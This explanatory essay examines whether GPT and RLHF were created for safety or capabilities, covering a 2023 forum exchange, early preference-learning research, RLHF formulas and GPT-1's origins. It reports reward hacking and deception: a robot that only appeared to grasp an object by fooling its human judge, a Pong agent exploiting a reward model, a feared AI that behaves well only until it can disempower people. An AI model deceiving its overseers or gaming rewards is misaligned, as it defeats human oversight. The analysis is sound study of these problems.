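# Were GPT and RLHF built for safety or for capabilities? The historical record and the dispute over it

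## The competing accounts and the terms needed to judge them

GPT, short for generative pre-trained transformer, is a series of language models that the AI company OpenAI has released since 2018. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a training method in which people compare a system's outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. OpenAI combined the two in ChatGPT, a chatbot it released in November 2022. People who work on the risks of AI disagree about why researchers developed GPT and RLHF. Some say the aim was to make AI safer, while others say it was to make AI more powerful and that the work was presented as safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival company founded by former OpenAI staff, say they are especially concerned about AI's dangers, but they also sell products that depend on generative pre-training and RLHF. The history therefore affects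 how much to trust what they say about safety.

### The exchange of January 2023

Paul Christiano was the first author of the 2017 paper on RLHF, as *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* (2023) notes, and he worked on the method at OpenAI until early 2021. He defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), which he posted on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT came out, on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people worried about AI write. A commenter complained that safety researchers kept producing things that made AI more capable, and found it odd that GPT and RLHF "were both developed as alignment strategies" when both had so many other uses. Christiano answered the comment line by line, and replied to that claim, "This is false, so it makes sense it would seem weird!"

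Someone asked where the claim about GPT came from. The explanation was second-hand. A machine that imitates people would supposedly be safer than one that learns by trial and error over many tasks, and so the creator of the architecture had turned to generating text. A reply in the same thread rejected this. Ordinary language-processing researchers at Google had introduced the transformer, the neural-network design on which GPT runs, and Alec Radford had then introduced generative pre-training at OpenAI "with no relationship to alignment." The commenter who had told the story looked into it and gave way. The mistake, on this commenter's own diagnosis, came from the vague motive behind much OpenAI research of the period: "lets make AGI, and lets make it good". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do.)

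Other accounts of where GPT came from fit the correction. *A History of Large Language Models* (Gundersen, 2025) traces the transformer to a 2017 paper from Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and adds that attention, the transformer's central mechanism, was invented earlier. *Comment by jph00*, posted on the forum Hacker News, reports that Radford cited three earlier language-processing systems, CoVE, ELMo and ULMFiT, as the inspirations for GPT. Its writer co-authored ULMFiT and so has an interest in the credit, which makes the comment fairly weak evidence on its own, but it also supports the correction. GPT's technical ancestors are methods for getting software to classify text and answer questions about it, and none of them arose from worry about dangerous machines.

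The concession concerned only the origin of GPT, and nobody in the thread took back the claim about RLHF. The statement Christiano called "false" was about both methods together, so an error about either one would make it false, and his own post presents RLHF as alignment research. The exchange also did not cover GPT-2, GPT-3, or OpenAI's reasons for spending so much on making the models larger. One participant in the thread defended the supposed plan of building text-imitators to avoid building agents as a reasonable idea. Christiano called it a "fictional strategy" and thought it would have been a bad one.

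### Language models, pre-training and human feedback

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In pre-training, engineers run the model over a very large body of text. At each step, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The engineers then adjust the model's internal numbers to lower the average penalty. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer at each step is the next token, so developers could keep adding data, model size and computing power, a process called scaling.

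Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to help. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

Developers have two main ways to train a base model to follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on examples of good answers. In RLHF, people compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to score well on the reward model. The difference matters to people who worry about safety because training on demonstrations does not push a model to do things a demonstrator would not do, whereas training for a high score may lead it to unforeseen ways of getting one, some of them harmful. Christiano accepted this point in the thread but doubted that most critics of RLHF had it in mind.

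Another commenter there argued that fine-tuning also leaves people with less idea of what a model is doing. A base model's numbers are probabilities of the next piece of text, the commenter said, but after fine-tuning they measure some opaque kind of goodness, and it becomes unclear what the model is trying to maximise. The reply was that the training target is clear in both cases, since one uses prediction error and the other uses reward, but that neither target shows what the finished model itself aims at, if anything. The commenter then made a stronger argument, that fine-tuning has more room to go wrong because developers pre-train on vast amounts of text but fine-tune on comparatively little human preference data, which comes from biased raters.

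People also use the term RLHF loosely. As a participant in the 2023 thread pointed out, some mean only training against a reward model, while others mean any method that uses human reviewers' ratings as its signal. Of the two OpenAI models that came up most often in the argument, only text-davinci-003 fits the narrow definition. According to OpenAI's index of models, the company trained it by reinforcement learning against a reward model, but made text-davinci-002 by fine-tuning on the outputs reviewers had rated highest. One critic cited a well-known essay on "mode collapse", the loss of variety in a model's answers, as evidence against RLHF, but the essay was about text-davinci-002. Other claims about RLHF's effects need to be checked for the same mistake by confirming that the model was trained against a reward model.

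### What people mean by alignment

Alignment, in the broadest sense, means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The term covers work with two rather different aims.

Those who fear catastrophe worry about systems more capable than their overseers. In the thread, Christiano described his main concern as an AI that developers have selected for getting high reward, and that disempowers humanity as a way to get it. Such a system might behave well for as long as its overseers could correct it, so its good behaviour until then would be little evidence of how it would behave afterwards. The problem is to find training and checks that still work when people can no longer judge the results themselves.

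A company selling a chatbot has a more immediate need for software that follows instructions, stays on topic and does not embarrass anyone. One of Christiano's critics in the thread said RLHF was commercially attractive partly because it gave developers fine control over a chatbot. They could, for example, stop it from saying controversial things, which had been the main problem with earlier chatbots.

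The same training run can serve both aims, and an engineer can accurately call it alignment in either sense. But success at the commercial aim is weak evidence of success at the other. A model that has learned to please raters may be safe, but it may also fail in the way Christiano fears. Christiano did not count every improvement in RLHF as progress on alignment. He valued the early work largely as groundwork for scalable oversight, meaning methods that would let people supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to judge unaided. So two people can agree on every fact about RLHF and still disagree about whether it "was alignment", because one is thinking of what it was a step towards and the other of what it can do.

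### Three accounts of the history

According to one account, GPT and RLHF were both safety projects. The strong version is that researchers chose each method because they thought it less dangerous than the alternatives. The commenter withdrew that claim for the original GPT. The weaker version is that OpenAI's mission was to make AGI turn out well, so whatever it built served that end. Staff may honestly have felt this way, but the same argument would apply to an OpenAI program for playing video games, so it gives no reason to call GPT in particular a safety project.

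The opposite account holds that both were capabilities work that was labelled as safety. Capabilities work is research whose purpose or main effect is to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with fewer resources. Supporters of this account point to what happened afterwards and to the incentives. The 2023 commenter suggested that researchers who avoid the hard problems of alignment end up drawing "very pretty lines on graphs so you can justify your existence to your employer". Christiano denied that this described his own motives, and added that the course of his life made it implausible even from outside. Commercial usefulness alone cannot prove this account, because a machine that does what people want is easier to sell even if its makers sincerely built it for safety.

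On the remaining account, the answer differs by project and by year. This is roughly Christiano's position. He treats the first GPT as ordinary language research, and RLHF as alignment research that he and others did before it mattered commercially. He thinks the better argument that safety researchers did harm concerns their part in training language models, more than their work on RLHF. So people with safety motives did work on language models, even if the first GPT owed nothing to them. A mixed account is weak because its holder can make an exception for each awkward fact. It can be tested only when its holder commits to particular dates.

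| Date | Event | Line of work |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Christiano begins publishing posts on training AI from human judgements | Human feedback |
| June 2017 | Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, publish the RLHF paper, on simulated robots and Atari games | Human feedback |
| June 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer | Language models |
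| June 2018 | OpenAI publishes the first GPT, now usually called GPT-1 | Language models |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and at first holds back the full model, which it releases in November | Language models |
| September 2019 | OpenAI researchers publish a paper applying RLHF to a version of GPT-2 | Both |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper; paid access to the model follows | Language models |
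| 2021 | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic | Both |
| January 2022 | OpenAI presents InstructGPT, versions of GPT-3 that it trained on human feedback to follow instructions | Both |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Both |

The published work on GPT and on RLHF ran separately until September 2019, so a statement about "GPT and RLHF" in 2018 combines two lines of work that their makers had not yet combined in print. However, Radford had already helped Christiano try out human feedback on an older kind of language model in 2017, a year before GPT-1. OpenAI had no language model on sale before the middle of 2020, which is evidence against a commercial explanation of the 2017 and 2019 papers, at least one based on immediate revenue. The people involved, or their managers, may still have simply wanted more powerful systems.

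### Purpose, motive, reason and effect

Much of the dispute comes from treating four questions as one: what purpose a paper gave for the work, why particular people did it, why the organisation paid for it, and what effects it had.

The answers can differ without anyone lying. Suppose a team trains a language model on human feedback. Its paper presents the work as a way to get summaries that readers prefer. One member joined because she expects AI to outgrow human supervision and wants to practise on an easy case. The company supplies the computers because customers will pay for a model that follows instructions. The product succeeds, and competitors double their spending on AI. The correct answer to whether this was "really" a safety project depends on whether the question is about the paper's stated aim, the member's motive, the company's reason for funding the work, or its effects. The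 commenter who found it weird that alignment strategies had so many commercial uses was inferring the researchers' motives from the effects of their work.

Papers and announcements are the best evidence of stated purpose, because they are dated and their authors wrote them before knowing how things would turn out. They are much less reliable as evidence of motive. By Christiano's account, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 doubted that anyone could afford to train AI on human judgements. Someone writing a paper for those readers would argue that the method was practical, whatever they feared about the distant future. We can therefore conclude little about authors' motives from a paper that doesn't mention catastrophe, or from one that includes a paragraph about safety, since such a paragraph is easy to add.

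The best evidence of researchers' motives is often their own word, but its weight depends on when they gave it. Christiano's defence of RLHF came after ChatGPT had made the technique famous and critics had begun to blame him for it. His 2015 posts are stronger evidence of his aims because he wrote them before he worked full-time at OpenAI and before there was any product. In the 2023 discussion, he conceded that people can be expected to underestimate the risks of their own work, partly because they are attached to it and partly because the least worried people choose to do it. Testimony about colleagues is weaker still. Christiano and his main critic in that discussion were both well informed, but they disagreed about the motives of John Schulman, who was active in their own field and whose team Christiano believed had built ChatGPT. The critic thought Schulman was motivated by safety and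 guessed that he would have dropped RLHF if someone had convinced him that it was clearing the way for commercial products. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

An organisation's reasons are harder to establish, because its founding documents don't explain how it spends its money. *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, a post on the same forum, quotes the terms of OpenAI's commercial arm, under which duties to the mission "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". It also quotes the company's charter, which promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. These texts show what OpenAI promised, but not why its leaders gave computing power to one project rather than another in a given year. Internal emails, board papers and sworn testimony can explain such decisions.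 Court cases sometimes make this evidence public, but the two sides choose what to put before the court. Journalists similarly depend on whoever agrees to talk.

Product documents mostly record what a company told its customers, which is another kind of stated purpose. They also help establish which method was used to train which model. For example, OpenAI's model index showed that text-davinci-002, which had been cited as evidence against RLHF, was not trained with it.

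None of this measures the work's effect, which has to be estimated by comparing what happened with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if nobody had done the work or if others had done it later. Usage figures alone don't provide this comparison. A critic in the thread supported his view of RLHF's importance with an estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. But those users had also been given a free, convenient chat window and a stronger underlying model than most of them had ever tried. Christiano thought that supervised training on good dialogues would have produced a very similar success. The critic thought it would not, and said this was probably the root of their disagreement.

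## What the papers on human feedback say about their aims

### Human feedback before OpenAI

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually changes to collect more of it. Somebody first has to write the reward function, the formula that turns behaviour into a number, and for many tasks nobody knows how. Years before OpenAI existed, several research groups got around this problem with a method that already included most of RLHF. They had people judge what a program did, fitted a model to the judgements, and used that model as the reward function.

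In *TAMER* (2008), W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, had nine people watch a program play Tetris and reward or punish its moves. The name stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Their algorithm fitted a simple model of how much the trainer would reward each possible placement of a piece, and the program chose the placement with the highest predicted reward. It looked no further ahead than the next reward, because Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer had already considered the longer-term consequences. By the third game the program was clearing about 66 lines a game, whereas an earlier learning program had needed 120 games to reach 50. Human feedback made the program learn faster, but programs that practised for thousands of games without a teacher eventually played far better, clearing hundreds of thousands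 of lines.

Knox and Stone wanted that speed, and they wanted people who couldn't program to be able to teach machines. Their 2008 paper mentioned wear on robots, financial losses and endangerment during training. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) added that a self-driving car shouldn't learn to drive by hitting barriers and endangering pedestrians. These harms happen while the system is learning, so they decrease when it needs fewer attempts. Neither paper raises the possibility that a fully trained system might be dangerous because it had learned the wrong goal.

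In 2008, researchers working on human feedback described part of the problem that later worried safety researchers. They wrote that a reward function is hard to define when a driver has to stay on the road, avoid obstacles and go fast all at once, and that for machines that serve people, the right behaviour may depend on the person. In *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) named two main benefits: agents learned faster and better, and users could decide which behaviour was correct. The second benefit is alignment in the everyday sense of making a machine do what its user intends.

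In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, a group in France wanted to train swarms of small robots (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011). Engineers usually train robots in simulation, but simulating a swarm takes a lot of computation, and small manufacturing differences between the robots make the simulation inaccurate. An expert can't demonstrate the right behaviour either, because she knows what the swarm should achieve but not what each robot should do. She can still tell which of two attempts went better. So the robot shows a behaviour, she ranks it against earlier ones, an algorithm fits a scoring function to the rankings, and the robot tries something new that scores well. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) chose the demonstrations more carefully, so that a couple of dozen rankings were enough on two test problems, one of them about cancer treatment. The abstracts and introductions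 of both papers give practical reasons for the work, and danger from AI isn't among them.

In similar work, *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng and colleagues, 2011) trained programs with a method that learns to rank the available options. Johannes Fürnkranz, Cheng and two others published a more formal treatment in 2012. That same year, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli based their method on comparisons between short stretches of behaviour, the kind of comparison RLHF later asked people to make. But they tested it on artificial answers generated by their own statistical model, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the paper usually treated as the start of RLHF.

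All this counts against the strong claim that RLHF exists because of worry about AI risk, since people who wanted to teach robots and game-playing programs had invented its main parts by 2012. But it doesn't explain why researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind adopted those parts in 2017 and put so much effort into making them work with large neural networks.

### How the 2017 method works

Christiano came to human feedback through his concern about AI risk, and his posts from 2015 on training AI by human evaluation were about keeping control of systems more capable than any that then existed. An obvious objection to training on people's judgements was the price, since a reinforcement learner may need thousands of hours of experience and nobody can pay people to watch all of it. A roboticist would want to reduce the number of human judgements simply to save money, but for someone with Christiano's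 worries this was safety work, because developers won't adopt a method of control they can't afford.

Christiano and colleagues trained two neural networks side by side. The first, called the policy, picks the next action of a simulated robot or a player in an Atari game. The second is the reward model, which gives a number to each moment of behaviour. Three processes run at once:

1. The policy acts, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
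2. The software cuts pairs of clips from this behaviour, each clip one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or marks the pair as impossible to compare.
3. A second algorithm keeps refitting the reward model to all the usable choices so far.

The researchers asked for comparisons because they found that people gave them more consistently than scores. To turn comparisons into rewards they used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that resembles the system for rating chess players. Let R(A) be the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A, and R(B) the same for clip B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

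P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose clip A has a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. Then exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, and the formula gives 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 12 and 11 would give the same answer.

Because people make mistakes, the researchers allowed for a 10% chance that an answer is random. The prediction in the example becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, which is 0.71. The penalty for each comparison, or loss, is the negative logarithm used in pre-training, applied here to the probability given to the clip the person chose. It is 0.34 if the person chose A, as predicted, and 1.23 if the person chose B. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip. Training changes the reward model to reduce the total penalty. The 10% allowance keeps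 the predicted probability of any choice from falling below 0.05, so the penalty for a comparison can't exceed about 3. Without it, a reward model that strongly favoured one clip would incur a huge penalty if a contractor pressed the wrong key.

Once the reward model can score any moment of behaviour, training the policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and the researchers used existing algorithms with mostly standard settings. The reward model keeps changing while the policy trains on it, so they chose algorithms that cope well with such changes. They also trained several reward models together and mostly showed people the pairs on which those models disagreed, to avoid collecting answers they could already predict. Choosing pairs this way made the results worse on some tasks.

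| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Usually close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Mixed: better than the standard algorithm on Enduro, a driving game, but stuck on the first level of Qbert |
| Backflip by a simulated one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A simulated two-legged robot moving on one leg | 800 | Learned |
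| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Nearly level for much of the time |

The last three tasks matter most for the paper's argument, because no reward function existed for them. Teaching the backflip took less than an hour of a person's time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did (about 0.1%, according to the abstract listed with the conference proceedings). The researchers calculated that training on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing, while 5,000 human comparisons cost about $36 at the American minimum wage. Since the two costs were already similar, they saw little to gain from reducing the amount of human feedback much further.

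The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Each robotics result with real human feedback comes from a single run. The paper describes the method as usable by non-experts. Contractors did supply most of the feedback, but the authors gave it themselves for two of the eight robotics tasks and all three new behaviours.

### One result, several stated purposes

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) says in its abstract that people need a way to communicate complex goals to reinforcement learning systems if those systems are to "interact usefully with real-world environments". It claims that its method reduces the cost of "human oversight" enough to make it practical for the most advanced systems of the time. The abstract does not mention risk, and a safety researcher could read "oversight" as control over a powerful machine, while an engineer could read the passage as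 being about the cost of labelling data.

In the introduction, Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons for the work. The first was about capabilities. Reinforcement learning had succeeded where the goal was easy to write down, and removing that restriction would expand its impact and "increase the reach of machine learning more broadly". The second was about systems pursuing the wrong goal. An engineer training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg might write a simple formula that roughly captures the task, and the robot might then score well on the formula without doing what anyone wanted. They linked this difficulty to "recent concerns about misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems", citing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which argues that machines much more intelligent than people could be catastrophic; an article by the computer scientist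 Stuart Russell on whether to fear very intelligent robots; and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Christiano had co-written. They wrote that communicating our real objectives to machines would be a significant step towards addressing these concerns.

The two reasons are compatible. People can't write down what they want, which both limits what reinforcement learning can do and makes it risky. Solving that problem serves both aims, so we can't tell from the introduction which one the authors cared about more. But the concern about misalignment appears in both the preprint and the conference version, which rules out one version of the sceptical account, that companies attached the language of misalignment to RLHF only once it had become a product.

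OpenAI presented the work differently to the public. It opens its announcement of 13 June 2017, *Learning from human preferences*, by calling the removal of hand-written goals a step towards "building safe AI systems", arguing that getting a complex goal slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behaviour. The announcement also describes the research as representative of the OpenAI safety team's work and invites readers to apply for jobs on the team. At least one later explainer of RLHF mistakenly reproduces the announcement's opening as the paper's abstract, which makes the paper look much more like a declared safety project than its real abstract does.

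DeepMind had published its own announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, the day before. In it, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) began with the benefits AI might bring and the need to build it responsibly, and introduced the paper as the first result of a collaboration with OpenAI on technical AI safety. They said that a person who gives feedback throughout training can spot and correct unwanted behaviour, which they called "a crucial part of any safety system".

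Both laboratories also described ways the method failed. Leike and colleagues reported that when people stopped giving feedback early in training on the video game Pong, the program began to reach situations that no person had judged, and the reward model overestimated their value. The program ended up hitting the ball back and forth forever without winning the point. OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only looked to the person watching as if it were holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

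The grasping robot is a small example of what Christiano feared. Training rewarded the robot for what a person believed had happened, and deceiving the person was easier than doing the task. An announcement meant only to make the method look safe could easily have left this out. But researchers enjoy showing videos of odd failures, and neither laboratory was selling anything based on the method, so the laboratories had little to lose by including it. Its inclusion is therefore weak evidence about anyone's motives.

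None of the three reviewers of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted it, mentioned safety or misalignment. One liked the paper and asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one. Another called it a trivial extension of earlier methods. The third hesitated to accept it because it seemed too close to existing work on learning from preferences, and wasn't convinced by its explanation of why learned rewards sometimes worked better than the true ones.

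That reception helps explain why the authors stressed scale and cost. They admitted that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as Akrour and colleagues, and said their main contribution was extending it to modern neural networks and much more complex behaviour. They had to make that case to reviewers who doubted that the paper offered anything new. A paragraph on Bostrom, however sincere, would not have answered that objection.

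### Human feedback applied to language models

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) moved the method from games to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They started with a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, that had 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The model served as the policy, and its actions were the words it produced. People saw four continuations of a text and picked the best. The reward model learned from these choices by the same formula as before, extended from two options to four.

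Language brought a difficulty that the game experiments hadn't posed in this form. The researchers asked people to judge only the style of a continuation, for instance whether it sounded positive. A model trained only to score well on that could drift into incoherent text that happened to please the reward model. So they subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

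Here x is the opening text, y is the continuation, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The new model gives the continuation probability π(y|x), and the original model gives it ρ(y|x). The number β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The logarithm, averaged over the new model's outputs, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

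In a made-up example with β set to 0.1, one continuation scores 2.0 on the reward model, but the new model is 1,000 times as likely to produce it as the original was. The logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so the penalty is 0.69 and the final reward is 1.31. A second continuation scores only 1.5, but the new model is just twice as likely to produce it. Its penalty is 0.07 and its final reward is 1.43, so training favours the second continuation. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty because it keeps the model's answers varied, on topic and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. A reward model's scores are unreliable outside the range of its training data, as the Pong program had shown.

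The method needed little data for style tasks. After 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred the new model's text to the original's 88% of the time for positivity and 86% of the time for vivid description. They also preferred it 77% of the time to text from a model trained against an automatic classifier of positive and negative reviews. Using 20,000 comparisons gave no improvement over 5,000.

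Summarising was harder. The researchers used 60,000 human comparisons to train models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. They described the resulting models as "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source but skipped irrelevant opening remarks. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by humans, but not to those produced by the simple method of copying the first three sentences.

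Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for the copying. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and they had told raters to mark down mistakes but not copying. Some raters may also have looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. If so, the model had learned to exploit that shortcut, and high ratings would partly reflect copying itself. The raters also judged differently from the researchers. When choosing among four options, where guessing gives 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with the hired raters only 38% of the time on positive style and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts. They warned that testing a model with the same raters who trained it shows only that it satisfies those raters.

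"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) joins the two aims that the 2017 paper's introduction had listed separately. Its abstract expresses the belief that learning rewards for language is "a key to making RL practical and safe for real-world tasks". The introduction gives a more specific motivation, which is to handle tasks that have too few good examples to learn from and no formula that measures success properly. A researcher with no interest in AI risk could have given the same reason for working on summaries. The introduction doesn't discuss catastrophe, but it says that language matters especially when a system has to communicate back to a person to help that person supervise it more accurately. It cites three 2018 papers on scalable oversight for this claim, and a reader has to know that literature to see why the claim is important.

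*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, the 2020 follow-up by Nisan Stiennon, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, was more explicit about its aims. It returned to summarising Reddit posts, with larger models and much closer contact with the raters, and again used a reward model fitted to comparisons and a penalty for drift. This time the models did more than copy. Readers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. The researchers also deliberately pushed the training too far, and found that beyond a certain point the reward model's scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less.

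"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) presented its method mainly as a way to produce better summaries than imitation or automatic measures could. Its introduction added that longer-term concerns about misaligned AI had partly motivated the work. It described a summariser's invented facts as fairly harmless and easy to spot, but warned that more powerful systems with more important jobs may make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. The paper kept the safety rationale of the earlier work as the method became more useful, and if anything stated it more plainly, at a time when OpenAI was beginning to sell access to its language models. The text is consistent with a steady purpose, but also with the safety framing having become more valuable to the company.

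### What RLHF was supposed to lead to

RLHF works only as well as people can judge a system's output. OpenAI had conceded in its 2017 announcement that someone without a good grasp of the task may give poor feedback. If future systems write computer programs too long for anyone to check, or plans whose consequences nobody can foresee, people may reward whatever looks good. The three papers that Ziegler and colleagues cited each proposed a way to help people judge such work.

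Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems give competing answers and take turns criticising each other, a person decides who won, and training rewards the winner. If one system recommends a medical treatment and its opponent points to a flaw in the key study, the judge may well be able to confirm the flaw, even if they might never have found it alone. Debate is closely related to RLHF because a person again chooses between two outputs, and a reward model can learn to predict the verdict. The proposal depends on true arguments being easier to defend than false ones in front of a human judge, because if persuasive falsehoods usually won, the training would produce skilled deceivers.

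Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei described amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of the current AI system, and combines the answers. Developers train the system to produce the combined answer directly, which makes it a little more capable, and then repeat the process with the improved system. In each round, the person and the copies together should be able to answer questions that neither the person nor the system could answer alone. The first experiments used algorithmic puzzles and trained the system on answers, without a reward model, so amplification is more a relative of RLHF than a direct extension of it. Both methods are meant to get a lot of training from a small amount of expensive human judgement. One worry is that small errors build up over many rounds, or that some questions don't divide neatly into smaller ones.

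Recursive reward modelling, from Jan Leike and others at DeepMind, is RLHF applied repeatedly. Suppose an engineer wants an AI system to design computer chips but can't evaluate a finished design unaided. She could first use RLHF to train assistants for narrower jobs that she can judge, such as estimating how hot a chip will run or explaining part of the design. With their help she would compare whole designs, and her choices would train the reward model for the chip-designing system. That system might then help her judge something harder. Each stage relies on the one before, so if an assistant had learned to give reassuring estimates because she prefers them, it would corrupt the training of the chip-designing system as well.

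The 2019 experiments, in which researchers tried to make GPT-2 write cheerful prose and passable summaries, look different alongside these proposals. Christiano, Irving and Amodei worked on the experiments, and all three had already published plans in which people supervise advanced AI with the help of other AI. Most of those plans need systems that can argue and explain in ordinary language, and people had to be able to train a language model on human preferences before they could try them. This also gave researchers with safety motives a reason to want better language models, and on this point the safety and capabilities descriptions of their work are hardest to separate.

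A research plan is better evidence than a paragraph in an introduction, because it takes effort to work out and commits its authors to something others can check. It still doesn't show that OpenAI paid for the experiments because of it, that every author shared it, or that the later steps would work. A company could also adopt the first step, sell it, and never get to the others.

### How much the stated aims prove

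The 2017 paper had a technical abstract and an introduction that mentioned both usefulness and misalignment, while the two announcements of the result led with safety. The same collaboration released the preprint and the announcements within days of each other, so its motives can't have changed between them. The intended readers were different, though. The abstract had to interest machine-learning researchers, while the announcements also addressed the public and people who might want to work on AI safety.

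A reader who saw only the abstract would probably call RLHF capabilities research, while one who saw only OpenAI's announcement would call it safety research. Both would be reading too much into a text written for a particular audience.

The papers are more useful for checking claims about dates. They show that researchers were connecting human feedback with misalignment in print by June 2017, well before ChatGPT, so the safety rationale was not invented after the product succeeded. They also show that others had built similar systems for ordinary engineering reasons up to nine years earlier, including TAMER and the work on robot swarms. Those systems count against the claim that only people worried about AI risk would have developed the method.

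## What the GPT papers and announcements say about their aims

### Predicting product reviews

Two months before the 2017 paper on human feedback, another group at OpenAI published *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), a study of Amazon reviews. Its lead author, Alec Radford, went on to develop GPT. The group wanted a neural network to learn useful things about text from unlabelled examples, and they tested it on sentiment, meaning whether a review is favourable. They suspected that earlier attempts had failed partly because the models were too small, and partly because researchers had trained them on novels and then tested them on reviews of consumer goods.

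The researchers spent about a month training a network on 82 million reviews to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character). The network, an older type than the transformer, kept a running summary of the text in 4,096 numbers. One of those numbers turned out to track sentiment. Used alone, it sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, while all 4,096 together reached 92.9%. On a standard set of sentences from film reviews, a simple classifier using the network's summary scored 91.8%, beating the previous record of 90.2% set by a combination of 30 models. When the researchers fixed the sentiment number at a positive or negative value, the network mostly generated reviews with that sentiment.

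The network had an internal setting that people could read and adjust, which might well have interested someone worried about AI. Radford and his co-authors called the result interpretable and manipulable, but the lesson they drew was about performance, that ordinary text prediction with no special changes was enough to produce good representations of text. The network stopped improving on reviews of restaurants and other businesses, so they proposed larger models and more varied data. The paper contains nothing on safety, alignment or misuse.

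### The first GPT

In June 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, proposed a way around a shortage. Raw text is plentiful, but examples that people have labelled for a particular task are scarce and expensive. So they trained a transformer to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books, and then fine-tuned it separately for each task on whatever labelled examples existed. During fine-tuning they also kept some of the original training going, by maximising

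L = L(task) + λ × L(text)

where L(task) is the log-probability that the model gives to the correct labels, L(text) is the log-probability that it gives to the words of the examples themselves, and λ was 0.5. The extra term seemed to help on large datasets but not on small ones.

The model, now called GPT-1, beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks. It gained 8.9 percentage points on a test of choosing the right ending for a story, and 5.7 on questions from school reading exams. When the researchers skipped pre-training and trained the same network only on labelled examples, its average score fell by 14.8 points. The model could also do some tasks before any fine-tuning. To classify a review, the researchers added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. They guessed that the model had learned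 such skills because those skills help with predicting text. OpenAI developed this idea much further with GPT-2 and GPT-3.

The GPT paper's stated aim is to make language software depend less on labelled data, and it has no passage on safety, alignment or misuse. Radford and colleagues named ULMFiT, by Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder, as among the work closest to their own. This confirms much of what Howard later wrote on Hacker News about GPT's origins, and it comes from people who had no stake in crediting him.

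The omission of safety from the GPT-1 paper deserves some weight because OpenAI's conventions did not require it. A year earlier, Christiano and colleagues had mentioned misalignment in the introduction to an equally technical paper. If Radford and colleagues had seen text prediction as a safer route to AGI, they could have said so in a sentence. They may still have held views that they left out, but nothing they published with the model supports the claim that they chose it for safety.

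### The Charter's argument for staying at the frontier

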